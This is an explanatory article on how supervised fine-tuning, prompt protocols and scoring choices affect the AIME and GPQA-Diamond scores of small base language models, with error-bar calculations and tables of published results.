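# What supervised fine-tuning reveals in base language models, and when small-model benchmark comparisons are fair

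## What are base models, supervised fine-tuning, AIME and GPQA-Diamond?

A base model is a language model that has been through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts, token by token. When researchers test a base model on exam questions, fine-tune it briefly on worked solutions and test it again on the same questions, the second score is often far higher. The difference between the two scores is the elicitation gap. It matters when judging what a model learned in pretraining and when comparing a small model with a large one. If only one of the two has been fine-tuned this way, the result mixes a difference in size with a difference in training. Much of the evidence comes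 from AIME, a school mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### From pretraining to reasoning models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, the developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, repeatedly adjusting its parameters (the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. To produce text, the model picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At any temperature above zero, the model can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question.

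Nothing in this procedure marks a question as a request. A base model continues a document, where a question may precede an answer, another question or a page of links. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, fragments of web metadata and the place of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size with further training, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops. Both outputs contain the fact, but a scoring rule that expects a short answer might credit only one of them.

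Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. Lambert sorts it into three methods. SFT usually comes first, and preference fine-tuning then makes the model's outputs more like those people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the successful attempts. An instruction-tuned model has had SFT and usually preference tuning, and it responds to requests directly. A reasoning model has also learned to write out a long solution before its final answer. Developers train this behaviour with reinforcement learning, or with SFT on reasoning traces, which are long written solutions, usually from a stronger model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the other model is called the teacher.

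Many papers use the word "base" for whatever checkpoint their own training starts from. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), for example, the "Base" results include those of OLMo-3-7B-Think, which is a finished reasoning model.

### What supervised fine-tuning changes

An SFT example consists of a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T. Training drives down a quantity called the loss, which *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on post-training software, gives in essentially this form:

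$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, and each term is the probability the model gives to the next token of the answer, given the prompt and the earlier answer tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes hardest on the tokens where the given answer departs from what the model would have written. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, lowering the loss means raising the probability of the whole answer, given the prompt.

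This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that it usually leaves out the prompt's tokens, as Lambert describes in *Lecture 2*, so the model learns to write the responses rather than the prompts. The developer also puts each example in a fixed template that marks whose turn it is and where the answer ends. Step sizes are 10 to 100 times smaller than in pretraining.

The loss formula has no term for correctness, so learning to reproduce a wrong solution lowers the loss as well as learning to reproduce a right one. In a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, only a handful state the final answer. The rest show how to start a solution, how to check a step, when to backtrack and when to stop. A small set of traces can therefore greatly change how a model writes its solutions while showing it few new facts, though researchers disagree about how much else the traces teach.

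Light SFT means SFT that is small compared with both pretraining and a developer's full post-training, with no reinforcement learning. "Light" covers a wide range of dataset sizes, so a claim about light SFT means little without the number of examples or tokens. Lambert says the useful minimum is 1,000 to 10,000 good examples within one domain, while a general-purpose model normally uses about a million prompts. Tülu 3's SFT dataset had about 300 million tokens, and a year later Olmo 3's reasoning SFT dataset had about 20 billion.

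### The two benchmarks

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour exam with 15 questions, each with an integer answer from 0 to 999. The Mathematical Association of America invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on one of its feeder contests and the top 5% on the other. There are two versions a year, AIME I on the main date and AIME II on an alternate date, and a student may take only one. Language model evaluations generally use both, for a total of 30 problems a year. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), for instance, takes 15 from each. The median human score has historically been 4 to 6 out of 15, according to *AIME* (2026), a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI.

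The usual prompt tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, and a program compares the boxed number with the official one. A blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries, so guessing on all 30 problems gives 0.03 correct answers on average. Any score well above zero therefore reflects either problem-solving or memory, and memory is a real possibility because past exams are public. Contamination means that benchmark questions, or close paraphrases of them, appear in the training data. A model whose training data predates the exam is the safest against it. Difficulty also varies by year. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) breaks down results on AIME exams from 1983 to 2025 and finds large differences between years, so a score "on AIME" with no year is hard to interpret.

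GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) contains 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts, people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. GPQA-Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The human scores above are for the full set and don't apply to Diamond, because its questions were selected based on who answered them correctly.

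Each GPQA-Diamond question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. If a model solves a fraction k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, and a score of 40% corresponds to k = 20%. This is only a rough correction, because partial knowledge can rule out one or two options. The score also depends on how the model words its answers. The scorer in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) searches the output for a few fixed phrases in which the word "answer" comes before a letter in brackets. A model that reaches the right option but words it differently gets no credit, so a base model can score below 25% even if it picks the right option at least as often as guessing would.

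Leading models now score close to the maximum on both tests. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA-Diamond when the benchmark came out. The best result in Vals AI's table of September 2026 is 95.45%. On AIME, the best result in its table of April 2026 is 98.13% for the 2024 and 2025 exams combined. Vals AI has stopped running either test on new models. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing firm, dropped GPQA-Diamond from its main index in September because it considered the test saturated, and Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* also concludes that GPQA is saturated. The tests can still distinguish among small models and among base models, but those scores are also rising toward the maximum. Qwen 3.8 27B, which has a small fraction of the parameters of the largest open models, scores 88.89% on GPQA-Diamond.

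### Prompts, token budgets and repeated samples

A prompted score is the benchmark score a base model gets with its weights unchanged, under a stated prompt and scoring rule. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and instructions. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question; Vals AI uses five for GPQA-Diamond. Besides helping with the science, the examples give a base model a pattern to continue. The evaluation protocol consists of the prompt format, the number of examples, the decoding settings such as temperature, the token limit and the scoring rule.

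The token limit, or token budget, is the number of tokens a model may generate before it must answer. It matters most for reasoning models. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, the average response to an AIME problem is between 17,000 and 19,200 tokens long for both models tested, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-3-7B-Think. A budget of 8,000 would cut off many of those responses before they reached an answer, lowering the score even though the model hadn't changed. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) counts tokens in two ways when a method samples several solutions to one question. The total over all the solutions measures the computation, and the length of the longest one sets the minimum waiting time.

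A size class is a group of models with similar parameter counts, such as 3 to 4 billion or 30 billion. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so their size class depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. For example, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which Agarwal and colleagues tested, has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active at a time.

Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is right. Testers estimate it by sampling several answers per question and averaging, and papers write avg@8 for an average over eight. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. For a single question on which the model succeeds with probability q, that is

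$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

and the benchmark figure is the average over questions. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-1.7B had an avg@8 between 33.3% and 35.8% over three random seeds, and a pass@8 between 53.3% and 66.7%. If the model had the same 35% chance on every problem, pass@8 would be 1 − 0.65⁸, or 97%. The measured value is so much lower because the chances are very unequal. Some problems the model solves nearly every time, while on a third to a half of them it failed in all eight attempts.

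### The margin of error on a score

Thirty questions are very few, and the size of the resulting error follows from a short calculation. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let p be the probability of a right answer. The mean of this count is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of its square is also p, and the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, which gives a standard error of

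$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points for the 30 problems of one AIME year and 3.6 points for the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 50% on one year of AIME is compatible with a true score between 32% and 68%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that the formula treats the questions as a random sample from a large hypothetical pool of similar questions, and that the aim is to estimate the model's score on the whole pool.

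The formula fails for scores near 0 or 100%, and base models often score near 0 on AIME. A model that gets 0 out of 30 questions right has a standard error of zero, as though its true accuracy were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small benchmarks and found that the formula's intervals contain the true value less often than they should. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 0 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 11%.

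Sampling more answers to each question helps only in part. Miller splits the variance in two. One part comes from which questions happen to be on the test, and the other from the randomness of the model's answers to those questions. With K answers per question,

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q) + \frac{E[q(1-q)]}{K}\right)$$

where q is again the model's chance of success on a particular question. More samples shrink the second term and leave the first alone. In Miller's worked example q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6 before division by K. Applied to the two benchmarks, that example gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

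| Test | Questions | One answer each | Eight answers each | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| AIME, two years | 60 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Real models may gain less from repeated runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems and found that about 80% of the problems gave the same result all five times. For the median model, unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by at most 14%, compared with 42% in Miller's example. However, they used a low temperature and leave open whether the same holds at the higher temperatures common in pass@k work.

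Repeated sampling helps more when the goal is only to measure how well a model does on these 30 problems, not how it might do on others. The only error then comes from randomness in the model's answers, and averaging can make that error as small as one likes, though it takes many samples. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports a test in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered each AIME 2025 problem 512 times. Averages over 16 answers still varied by several points, and the paper recommends at least 64. For single runs, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between random seeds on small benchmarks. The top of that range is hard to reconcile with the formula, since independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. The paper is right, though, that solving one more AIME problem moves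 the score by 3.3 points.

### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show an ability it has, from a better prompt to fine-tuning. A post-SFT score is the model's score on the same benchmark after a stated SFT recipe, meaning the examples, their number and the training settings. The elicitation gap is then

$$\text{elicitation gap} = \text{post-SFT score} - \text{prompted score}$$

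The gap depends on the model, the prompt and the fine-tuning recipe. For example, a hypothetical base model might score 10% with a zero-shot prompt and 20% with five solved examples. It might score 40% after SFT on 1,000 traces, or 55% after SFT on 50,000 traces. Depending on which scores are compared, the gap is 20, 30, 35 or 45 points. Recipes do differ this much in practice. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute for AI raised the benchmark average of OLMoE Instruct, a small model first released in autumn 2024, from 35 to 48 mainly by redoing its post-training. A change in protocol between the two measurements, such as a larger token budget for the fine-tuned model, can also look like an effect of the training.

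A gap has a wider margin of error than either of its scores would suggest. If two scores near 50% came from separate sets of 30 questions, the standard error of their difference would be 12.9 points. Because both come from the same questions, a question-by-question comparison does better. Miller gives the formula:

$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\,r\,SE_1\,SE_2}$$

where r is the correlation between the two sets of question scores. With r = 0.5, the error on an AIME gap falls back to 9.1 points. A gap of 10 points on one year's problems, with one answer per problem, could easily be chance, and a gap of 40 could not.

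The name also implies that the model had the ability before fine-tuning, which the subtraction cannot establish. Lambert thinks this view of post-training is likely to hold for lighter recipes and to fail for the compute-heavy training of frontier models. Fine-tuning can also raise a score because the SFT data is contaminated with benchmark questions, or because it resembles the benchmark's task and format without containing its questions, which is called training on the test task. For example, a model trained on thousands of competition problems with boxed integer answers has an advantage on AIME over one that was not, even if none of those problems came from AIME.

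## Why does a prompted base model score below what it can do?

To earn a mark on a benchmark, a model has to work out the answer and then present it in a form the scorer accepts. A base model hasn't been trained to present answers that way, so it can lose marks on questions it can solve. The invented outputs below are responses to a prompt with a question about the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2.5 hours, and an instruction to end with a line that starts with "Answer:". The right answer is 72 km/h.

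### Five ways to lose a mark

The model may continue the text instead of answering, for example with the next question on a worksheet:

> How long would the same train take to cover 400 km? Give your answer to one decimal place. (3 marks)

*No Second Run* (Cai, Chen et al., 2026) describes a case from a pilot version of 801-30B-A3B, a base model with 30 billion parameters. When asked for a dinner recommendation, the model switched to a multiple-choice exercise about whether a sentence makes sense, and solved that. The developers traced the habit to poorly filtered synthetic questions in the pretraining data.

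Or the model answers and does not stop:

> 180 / 2.5 = 72. Answer: 72. Next problem: a cyclist covers 45 km in 3 hours. Find her average speed. Answer: 15. Next problem: a bus covers

If a base model answers a problem and then writes and answers a new one, a scorer that reads the last "Answer:" will pick up the answer to the wrong problem. Some testers therefore cut the output off where a new problem begins. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, but 12% of the responses they collected from Olmo-3-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, still ran to the limit of 31,744 tokens. The questions came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems.

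The answer can also be right and unreadable:

> Dividing 180 by 2.5 gives seventy-two, so the train averages seventy-two kilometres per hour.

Under one zero-shot prompt, Wang and colleagues could extract no answer from 94% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses, and the model scored 0.5% on MATH-500. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 18.7%. The examples show both the answer format and how to approach such problems, so format may not explain the whole increase. Even competent grading programs can disagree. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) used two programs to grade the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on MATH-500. The base model led by 10.8 points under one program and by 0.8 points under the other.

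A fourth kind of failure is an answer without working:

> Answer: 80

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out the steps lets it do more computation and build on intermediate results. Wang and colleagues give Olmo-3-7B a problem in which 834 students make up two-thirds of a school. If the response opens with "Answer", the model writes 1002, which is wrong, and stops after five tokens. If the response opens with "Okay", the model reasons for 335 tokens and reaches the correct answer, 1251.

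Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty because the model has to convert its choice into a letter. If the options are A: 60, B: 66, C: 72 and D: 80, a model that chooses 72 has to answer "C".

> 180 / 2.5 = 72, so the train averages 72 km/h. Answer: A

A base model can do the arithmetic correctly and still choose the wrong letter on a multiple-choice question. Small base models are especially prone to this because they have seen too little multiple-choice text to have learned how the format works.

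### How a score falls below chance

Mixing up the letters cannot by itself push a model far below 25% on a four-option test. A model that writes letters at random is right a quarter of the time, and so is a model that always writes A, if the correct answers are evenly spread. Unreadable outputs are different, because they earn nothing. If the scorer can extract a letter from a share r of the outputs, and a share a of those letters are right, then

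$$\text{score} = r \times a$$

GPQA questions have four choices, so guessing scores 25% on average. A model that guesses every time but gives a readable answer letter on only 60% of questions scores 0.6 × 25%, or 15%. A model that solves 20% of the questions and guesses on the rest would normally score 40%, but if only 60% of its answers are readable, it scores 24%, one point below chance. GPQA scores clearly below 25%, such as those Epoch AI has recorded, are therefore a sign of formatting problems.

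A score close to 25% is harder to interpret. *No Second Run* reports that the base model Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B scores 25.22% on the full GPQA set with a zero-shot prompt. Under the same settings, it scores 49.56% on MMLU-Pro, a broader test with up to ten options per question, so the scorer could evidently read many of its answers on that test. On GPQA, the model may have been guessing, or it may have done better than guessing but lost points because the scorer couldn't read some of its outputs. The share of outputs without an extractable answer would help show which explanation is right, but few papers report it.

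On a four-option multiple-choice test, a score below the 25% expected from guessing suggests a format problem, but AIME has no such baseline. Many base models score near zero on AIME, and the score alone doesn't show whether a model answered in the wrong format or couldn't solve the problems.

### Scoring options by their probability

On a multiple-choice test, the tester can avoid unreadable outputs by computing the probability the model assigns to each option and counting the most probable one as its choice, instead of having the model write an answer. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oslo, compares three versions of this method.

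| Formulation | What the prompt contains | What the tester scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question alone | The full text of each option |
| Multiple-choice | The question and the lettered options | The letters |
| Hybrid | The question and the options, without letters | The full text of each option |

In all three, the score of option i is its log-likelihood after the prompt x:

$$\ell_i = \sum_{j} \log P(a_i^{j} \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

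where the superscript j runs over the tokens of the option. In the multiple-choice formulation the option is a single letter, so the sum usually has one term. In the cloze formulation, the tester would ask how probable the words "72 km/h" are after the question about the train, then do the same for the other three speeds. The model never sees the options side by side.

Scoring full text brings in a bias towards short options, because every extra token lowers the sum. Suppose one option has two tokens with probability 0.3 each, and another has five tokens with probability 0.5 each. Their log-likelihoods are −2.4 and −3.5, so the short option wins, although the model found each token of the long one more predictable. Two corrections are common:

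$$s_i^{\text{char}} = \frac{\ell_i}{\text{characters in } a_i} \qquad\qquad s_i^{\text{PMI}} = \ell_i - \log P(a_i)$$

If the two options have 10 and 25 characters, dividing their log-probabilities by length gives −0.24 and −0.14, so the longer option scores higher. The second correction, pointwise mutual information, subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, which removes the advantage of phrases that are likely whatever the question is.

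The tester must also choose a metric. Accuracy gives one point if the right option has the highest score and zero otherwise. Answer probability is the probability of the right option, exp(s), so it can show progress before that option overtakes the others. Conditional probability divides answer probability by the sum of exp(s) over all the options.

Probability scoring doesn't let the model work through a problem before answering, which can hide much of what it can do on graduate-level science questions. The method is hardly usable on AIME, because AIME questions have no answer options to compare.

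### Which protocol is better depends on the size of the model

Qian and colleagues tested 26 models on 80 tasks. Each model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. The models share an architecture but differ in their pretraining data. A developer might use such small models to choose data for a large one, and would want the benchmark to rank the small models reliably.

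A prompted base model may not score below what it can do, but its rank against other models can depend on the test protocol. In one example, two protocols test six Norwegian models on the same tasks, each with five solved examples in the prompt. One uses the cloze formulation and accuracy, and the other uses the multiple-choice formulation and length-normalised answer probability. The two protocols produce largely opposite rankings. The model trained on the web corpus MADLAD-400 ranks first under the cloze protocol and last under the multiple-choice protocol, while two models trained on machine-translated text move from the bottom to the top.

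The six models make 15 pairs. The protocols rank 3 of these pairs in the same order and 12 in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is (3 − 12)/15 = −0.6.

The two protocols also differ in how they rescale and average the task scores, so we can't attribute the reversal to the question format alone. The study covers 1,488 possible protocols for multiple-choice tasks, and a single pair this far apart shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often.

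To find out which protocols are more trustworthy, Qian and colleagues used three criteria. Scores should rise as training goes on, the best model should stand well clear of chance relative to the noise, and the ranking of models should stay stable from one checkpoint to the next. They then compared protocols that differed in a single choice and counted how often each option did better. Five solved examples beat none in 70% of comparisons. Other preferences shifted with size:

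| Choice | Win rate, 2B models | Win rate, models of 7B to 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze formulation | 76% | 61% |
| Multiple-choice formulation | 20% | 38% |
| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |

The hybrid formulation, which was available only in Norwegian, gave the best results for the larger models. This pattern fits the idea that models learn the lettered format as they get larger. But there were only three larger models, with different architectures and training data, and Qian and colleagues call the differences suggestive. They also acknowledge that a protocol can meet all three criteria and still measure something narrow. If the pattern holds, giving a small and a large base model the same lettered test could penalise the small one for handling the format poorly, in addition to any weakness in science.

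### Two opening tokens

When a model writes its answer freely, much can depend on how the response begins. Wang and colleagues noticed this in 2,000 ordinary responses from Olmo-3-7B to MATH-500. Their prompt ended without a full stop, and most responses started by supplying one. What followed the full stop went with very different results:

| Start of the response | Share of responses | Correct |
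|---|---|---|
| Full stop, then a blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop, then a single new line | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

After a blank line, 95% of responses continued with "Okay" and usually went on to reason at length. After a single new line, the most common continuations were "Answer", which led to a correct result 14% of the time, and "Problem", which did so 1% of the time. On the 340 problems that drew both kinds of response, those with a blank line were correct 47 percentage points more often than the others, so differences in problem difficulty alone don't explain the gap.

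To test whether the opening causes the difference, Wang and colleagues supplied the first tokens themselves and let the model continue, with its weights unchanged. They found the tokens by an automatic search that never looked at the right answers. It began by listing the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the model was most likely to produce, averaged over 100 training problems. For each opening, the model then wrote 16 solutions to each of 30 training problems. The search kept the opening whose 16 solutions agreed with each other most, as measured by entropy:

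$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$$

where p(a) is the share of solutions that end in answer a. If all 16 agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, H is 1. The method assumes that a model which keeps reaching the same answer is more likely to be right. That is often true, though a model can also be consistently wrong.

For Olmo-3-7B, the search selected an opening of a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay". This raised the model's pass@1 on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. A version of the same base model that the Allen Institute had trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the selected opening was "Alright" followed by a comma, and the score rose from 72% to 87%.

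Several controls rule out simpler explanations for the gain from "Okay". Ten random openings scored between 27% and 47%, so changing the model's usual start is not enough to produce it. Some other openings made responses twice as long as "Okay" did but scored below the model's ordinary 42%, so length alone doesn't explain it either. Slightly more responses hit the token limit with "Okay" than without it, so it didn't help the model stop in time. Wang and colleagues also had one version of the model begin a response and another finish it. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued openings from the version trained with reinforcement learning, while that version scored only 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings.

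On harder problems, the opening no longer matches reinforcement learning, at least for Olmo-3-7B. It raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 12.0% to 23.3%, while the reinforcement-learned version got 35.2%. Qwen3-14B went from 10.1% to 30.0%, compared with 26.6% for a version that Wang and colleagues trained themselves, but the test has only 30 problems, so the difference between 30.0% and 26.6% is well within the margin of error. No opening they tried raised Llama-3.1-8B's zero-shot score above 2%.

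The difference between models probably comes from their training data. Olmo-3-7B's late pretraining data included synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of this data and retrained the model on it from an earlier checkpoint. With "Chicken" as the opening word, the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model retrained on the unedited data. So Olmo-3-7B had already been trained on long solutions before any post-training, and the opening word led it to produce similar ones. Base models that were never trained on such text may not show its 36-point gain. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, where they induced reasoning behaviours in base models by changing their internal activations.

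Olmo-3-7B scored 38.8% with four solved examples in the prompt, slightly less than with none. The examples were short textbook solutions, which may have made the model's answers shorter. Adding the "Okay" opening after the examples raised the score to 67.5%.

### When the base model beats its instruction-tuned version

In January 2026, Munjal and colleagues reported comparisons of base and instruction-tuned versions of models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and in some cases the base model scored higher. With a zero-shot prompt on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base version of Llama3-70B scored 90.8%, 32.7 points more than the instruction-tuned version. For Kimi-K2, the trillion-parameter model, the difference was 31.2 points.

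These are pass@20 scores. The instruction-tuned models sampled their 20 attempts at random, while the base models started each attempt from a different likely first token and then always picked the most probable next one. The base models' method guarantees 20 different openings, and the results for Olmo-3-7B show how much an opening can matter. Without any help, that model scored 42% on MATH-500 at pass@1 and 94% at pass@16. Munjal and colleagues leave testing the same method on instruction-tuned models to future work.

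The instruction-tuned scores are also suspiciously low. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama3-70B rose from about 58% to 91.5%, and the base model's lead shrank to 4 points. The prompt or the scorer had probably lowered its earlier score. The comparison is therefore good evidence that large base models can solve grade-school problems without fine-tuning, but poor evidence that instruction tuning makes models worse at them. On MATH-500, instruction tuning raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 29.0% to 67.2%.

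### Taking the best of several protocols

If any single protocol can hide what a model can do, one remedy is to try several and keep the best score. Evaluations of 801-30B-A3B during pretraining used this approach. For tests other than coding, the protocols included prompts with five solved examples, zero-shot prompts with two different answer formats, and scoring based on the probability of each option. The highest score on each benchmark served as an estimate of what the model could do at that point. On HumanEval, a coding test, the highest-scoring protocol changed during training, so using one protocol throughout would have distorted the trend.

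The obvious objection is that the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose a model's true score is the same under m protocols, and each measured score has a standard error σ. The errors are partly shared, because every protocol uses the same questions, and a shared error cannot make one protocol look better than another. If the errors have correlation ρ and are roughly normal, the expected excess of the maximum over the true score is

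$$\text{bias} = c_m\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where c is 0.56 for two protocols, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. For a model with a true score of 50%, one answer per question and ρ = 0.5, the bias in percentage points is:

| Protocols tried | AIME, one year | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 3.6 |

The bias is smaller if one protocol is truly much better than the others, because it will then usually score highest despite the noise. Qian and colleagues measured a related effect when they took the best of several prompt wordings. At the end of training, the best wording was 5.3 points more accurate than the average. But the gap was already 3.0 points at the first checkpoint, when the models had seen only 2 billion tokens and had learned very little. A good part of the final 5.3 points therefore probably comes from picking the highest of several noisy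 scores.

So the objection holds for differences of a few points, and for larger ones on a single year of AIME, but it cannot account for a rise from 42% to 78% on 500 problems. Choosing the protocol on one set of questions and reporting the score on another also answers the objection. Wang and colleagues did this by choosing openings on training problems and testing them on MATH-500. They then tried 500 openings on MATH-500 itself, and the best beat the one they had already chosen by only 1.1 points.

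Using a model's best score is also unfair if only one model gets that treatment. *No Second Run* compares seven base models and scores six of them with a single default protocol per benchmark. For Gemma-4-26B-A4B, it uses the highest of several scores, because the model followed instructions poorly and its results varied a great deal with the prompt. This advantage did not change the ranking, as Gemma still had the lowest average, 55.7% against 64.4% for the next model up.

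Even an unbiased maximum can underestimate ability, because it covers only the protocols the tester tried. A tester who tried only the zero-shot prompt and the four worked examples would have estimated Olmo-3-7B's ability at 42%.

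## How much does supervised fine-tuning add on AIME and GPQA-Diamond?

In ten comparisons using base models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 to 500,000 examples raised AIME scores by 18 to 51 points and GPQA-Diamond scores by 9 to 42 points. The prompt used to test the model before fine-tuning, the choice of training data and the length of training can each change the gain by more than 10 points.

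### What current base models score when prompted

Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, a report on two small models called Metis-1.6, tested 27 other open base models with the same software. Results for 13 of them, in percent:

| Base model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.7 |
| Nanbeige4.2 3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.3 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.8 |
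| Falcon-H1 3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0 | 3.3 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 3.3 | 0.0 | 30.8 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 0.0 | 3.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0 | 3.3 | 36.4 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.8 |

On AIME, each model got four worked examples and generated one answer per problem, always picking the most probable next token. Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, had the best result on AIME 2026, with two correct answers out of 30.

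For GPQA-Diamond, Vollmer gave the models no worked examples and scored the answer options by their probability, so the models could not write out any reasoning before answering. Random guessing on the 198 questions usually scores between 19% and 31%. Only four models in the table are clearly above that range, and all four have at least 7 billion parameters.

The AIME scores would differ under another protocol. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, used no worked examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning and allowed up to 32,768 tokens. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 12.0% on AIME 2024, and Granite-4.1-8B-Base scored 36.3%. In Vollmer's test, Granite solved none of the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. Vollmer's short worked examples may have led Granite to write short answers, as they seem to have done with Olmo-3-7B. The 2024 problems had also been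 public for longer, so they are more likely to be in the training data.

### Nine fine-tuning runs

The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), from a laboratory at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, gives scores after SFT for two of these base models. To compare its own 3-billion-parameter base model with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, the laboratory fine-tuned each of the three on three public SFT datasets, for a total of nine runs. Each run used 500,000 examples drawn at random from one dataset, for two epochs, and all runs used the same training settings. All the results are below, in percent. LCB is LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

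| SFT dataset | Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LCB v5 | LCB v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Post-Training-V1 | Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 90.4 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 17.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 37.9 | 29.6 | 91.1 | 48.9 | 27.6 | 28.1 |
| | Nanbeige4-3B | 52.9 | 40.8 | 93.4 | 53.4 | 35.9 | 34.0 |
| Ring-Lite-SFT | Qwen3-4B | 40.4 | 31.3 | 93.6 | 51.4 | 20.7 | 22.5 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 35.8 | 94.4 | 55.1 | 30.2 | 29.5 |
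| | Nanbeige4-3B | 56.8 | 45.3 | 95.5 | 57.7 | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| OpenThoughts3 | Qwen3-4B | 52.9 | 42.1 | 93.2 | 49.6 | 27.2 | 27.5 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 60.4 | 47.1 | 95.0 | 55.3 | 35.2 | 34.4 |
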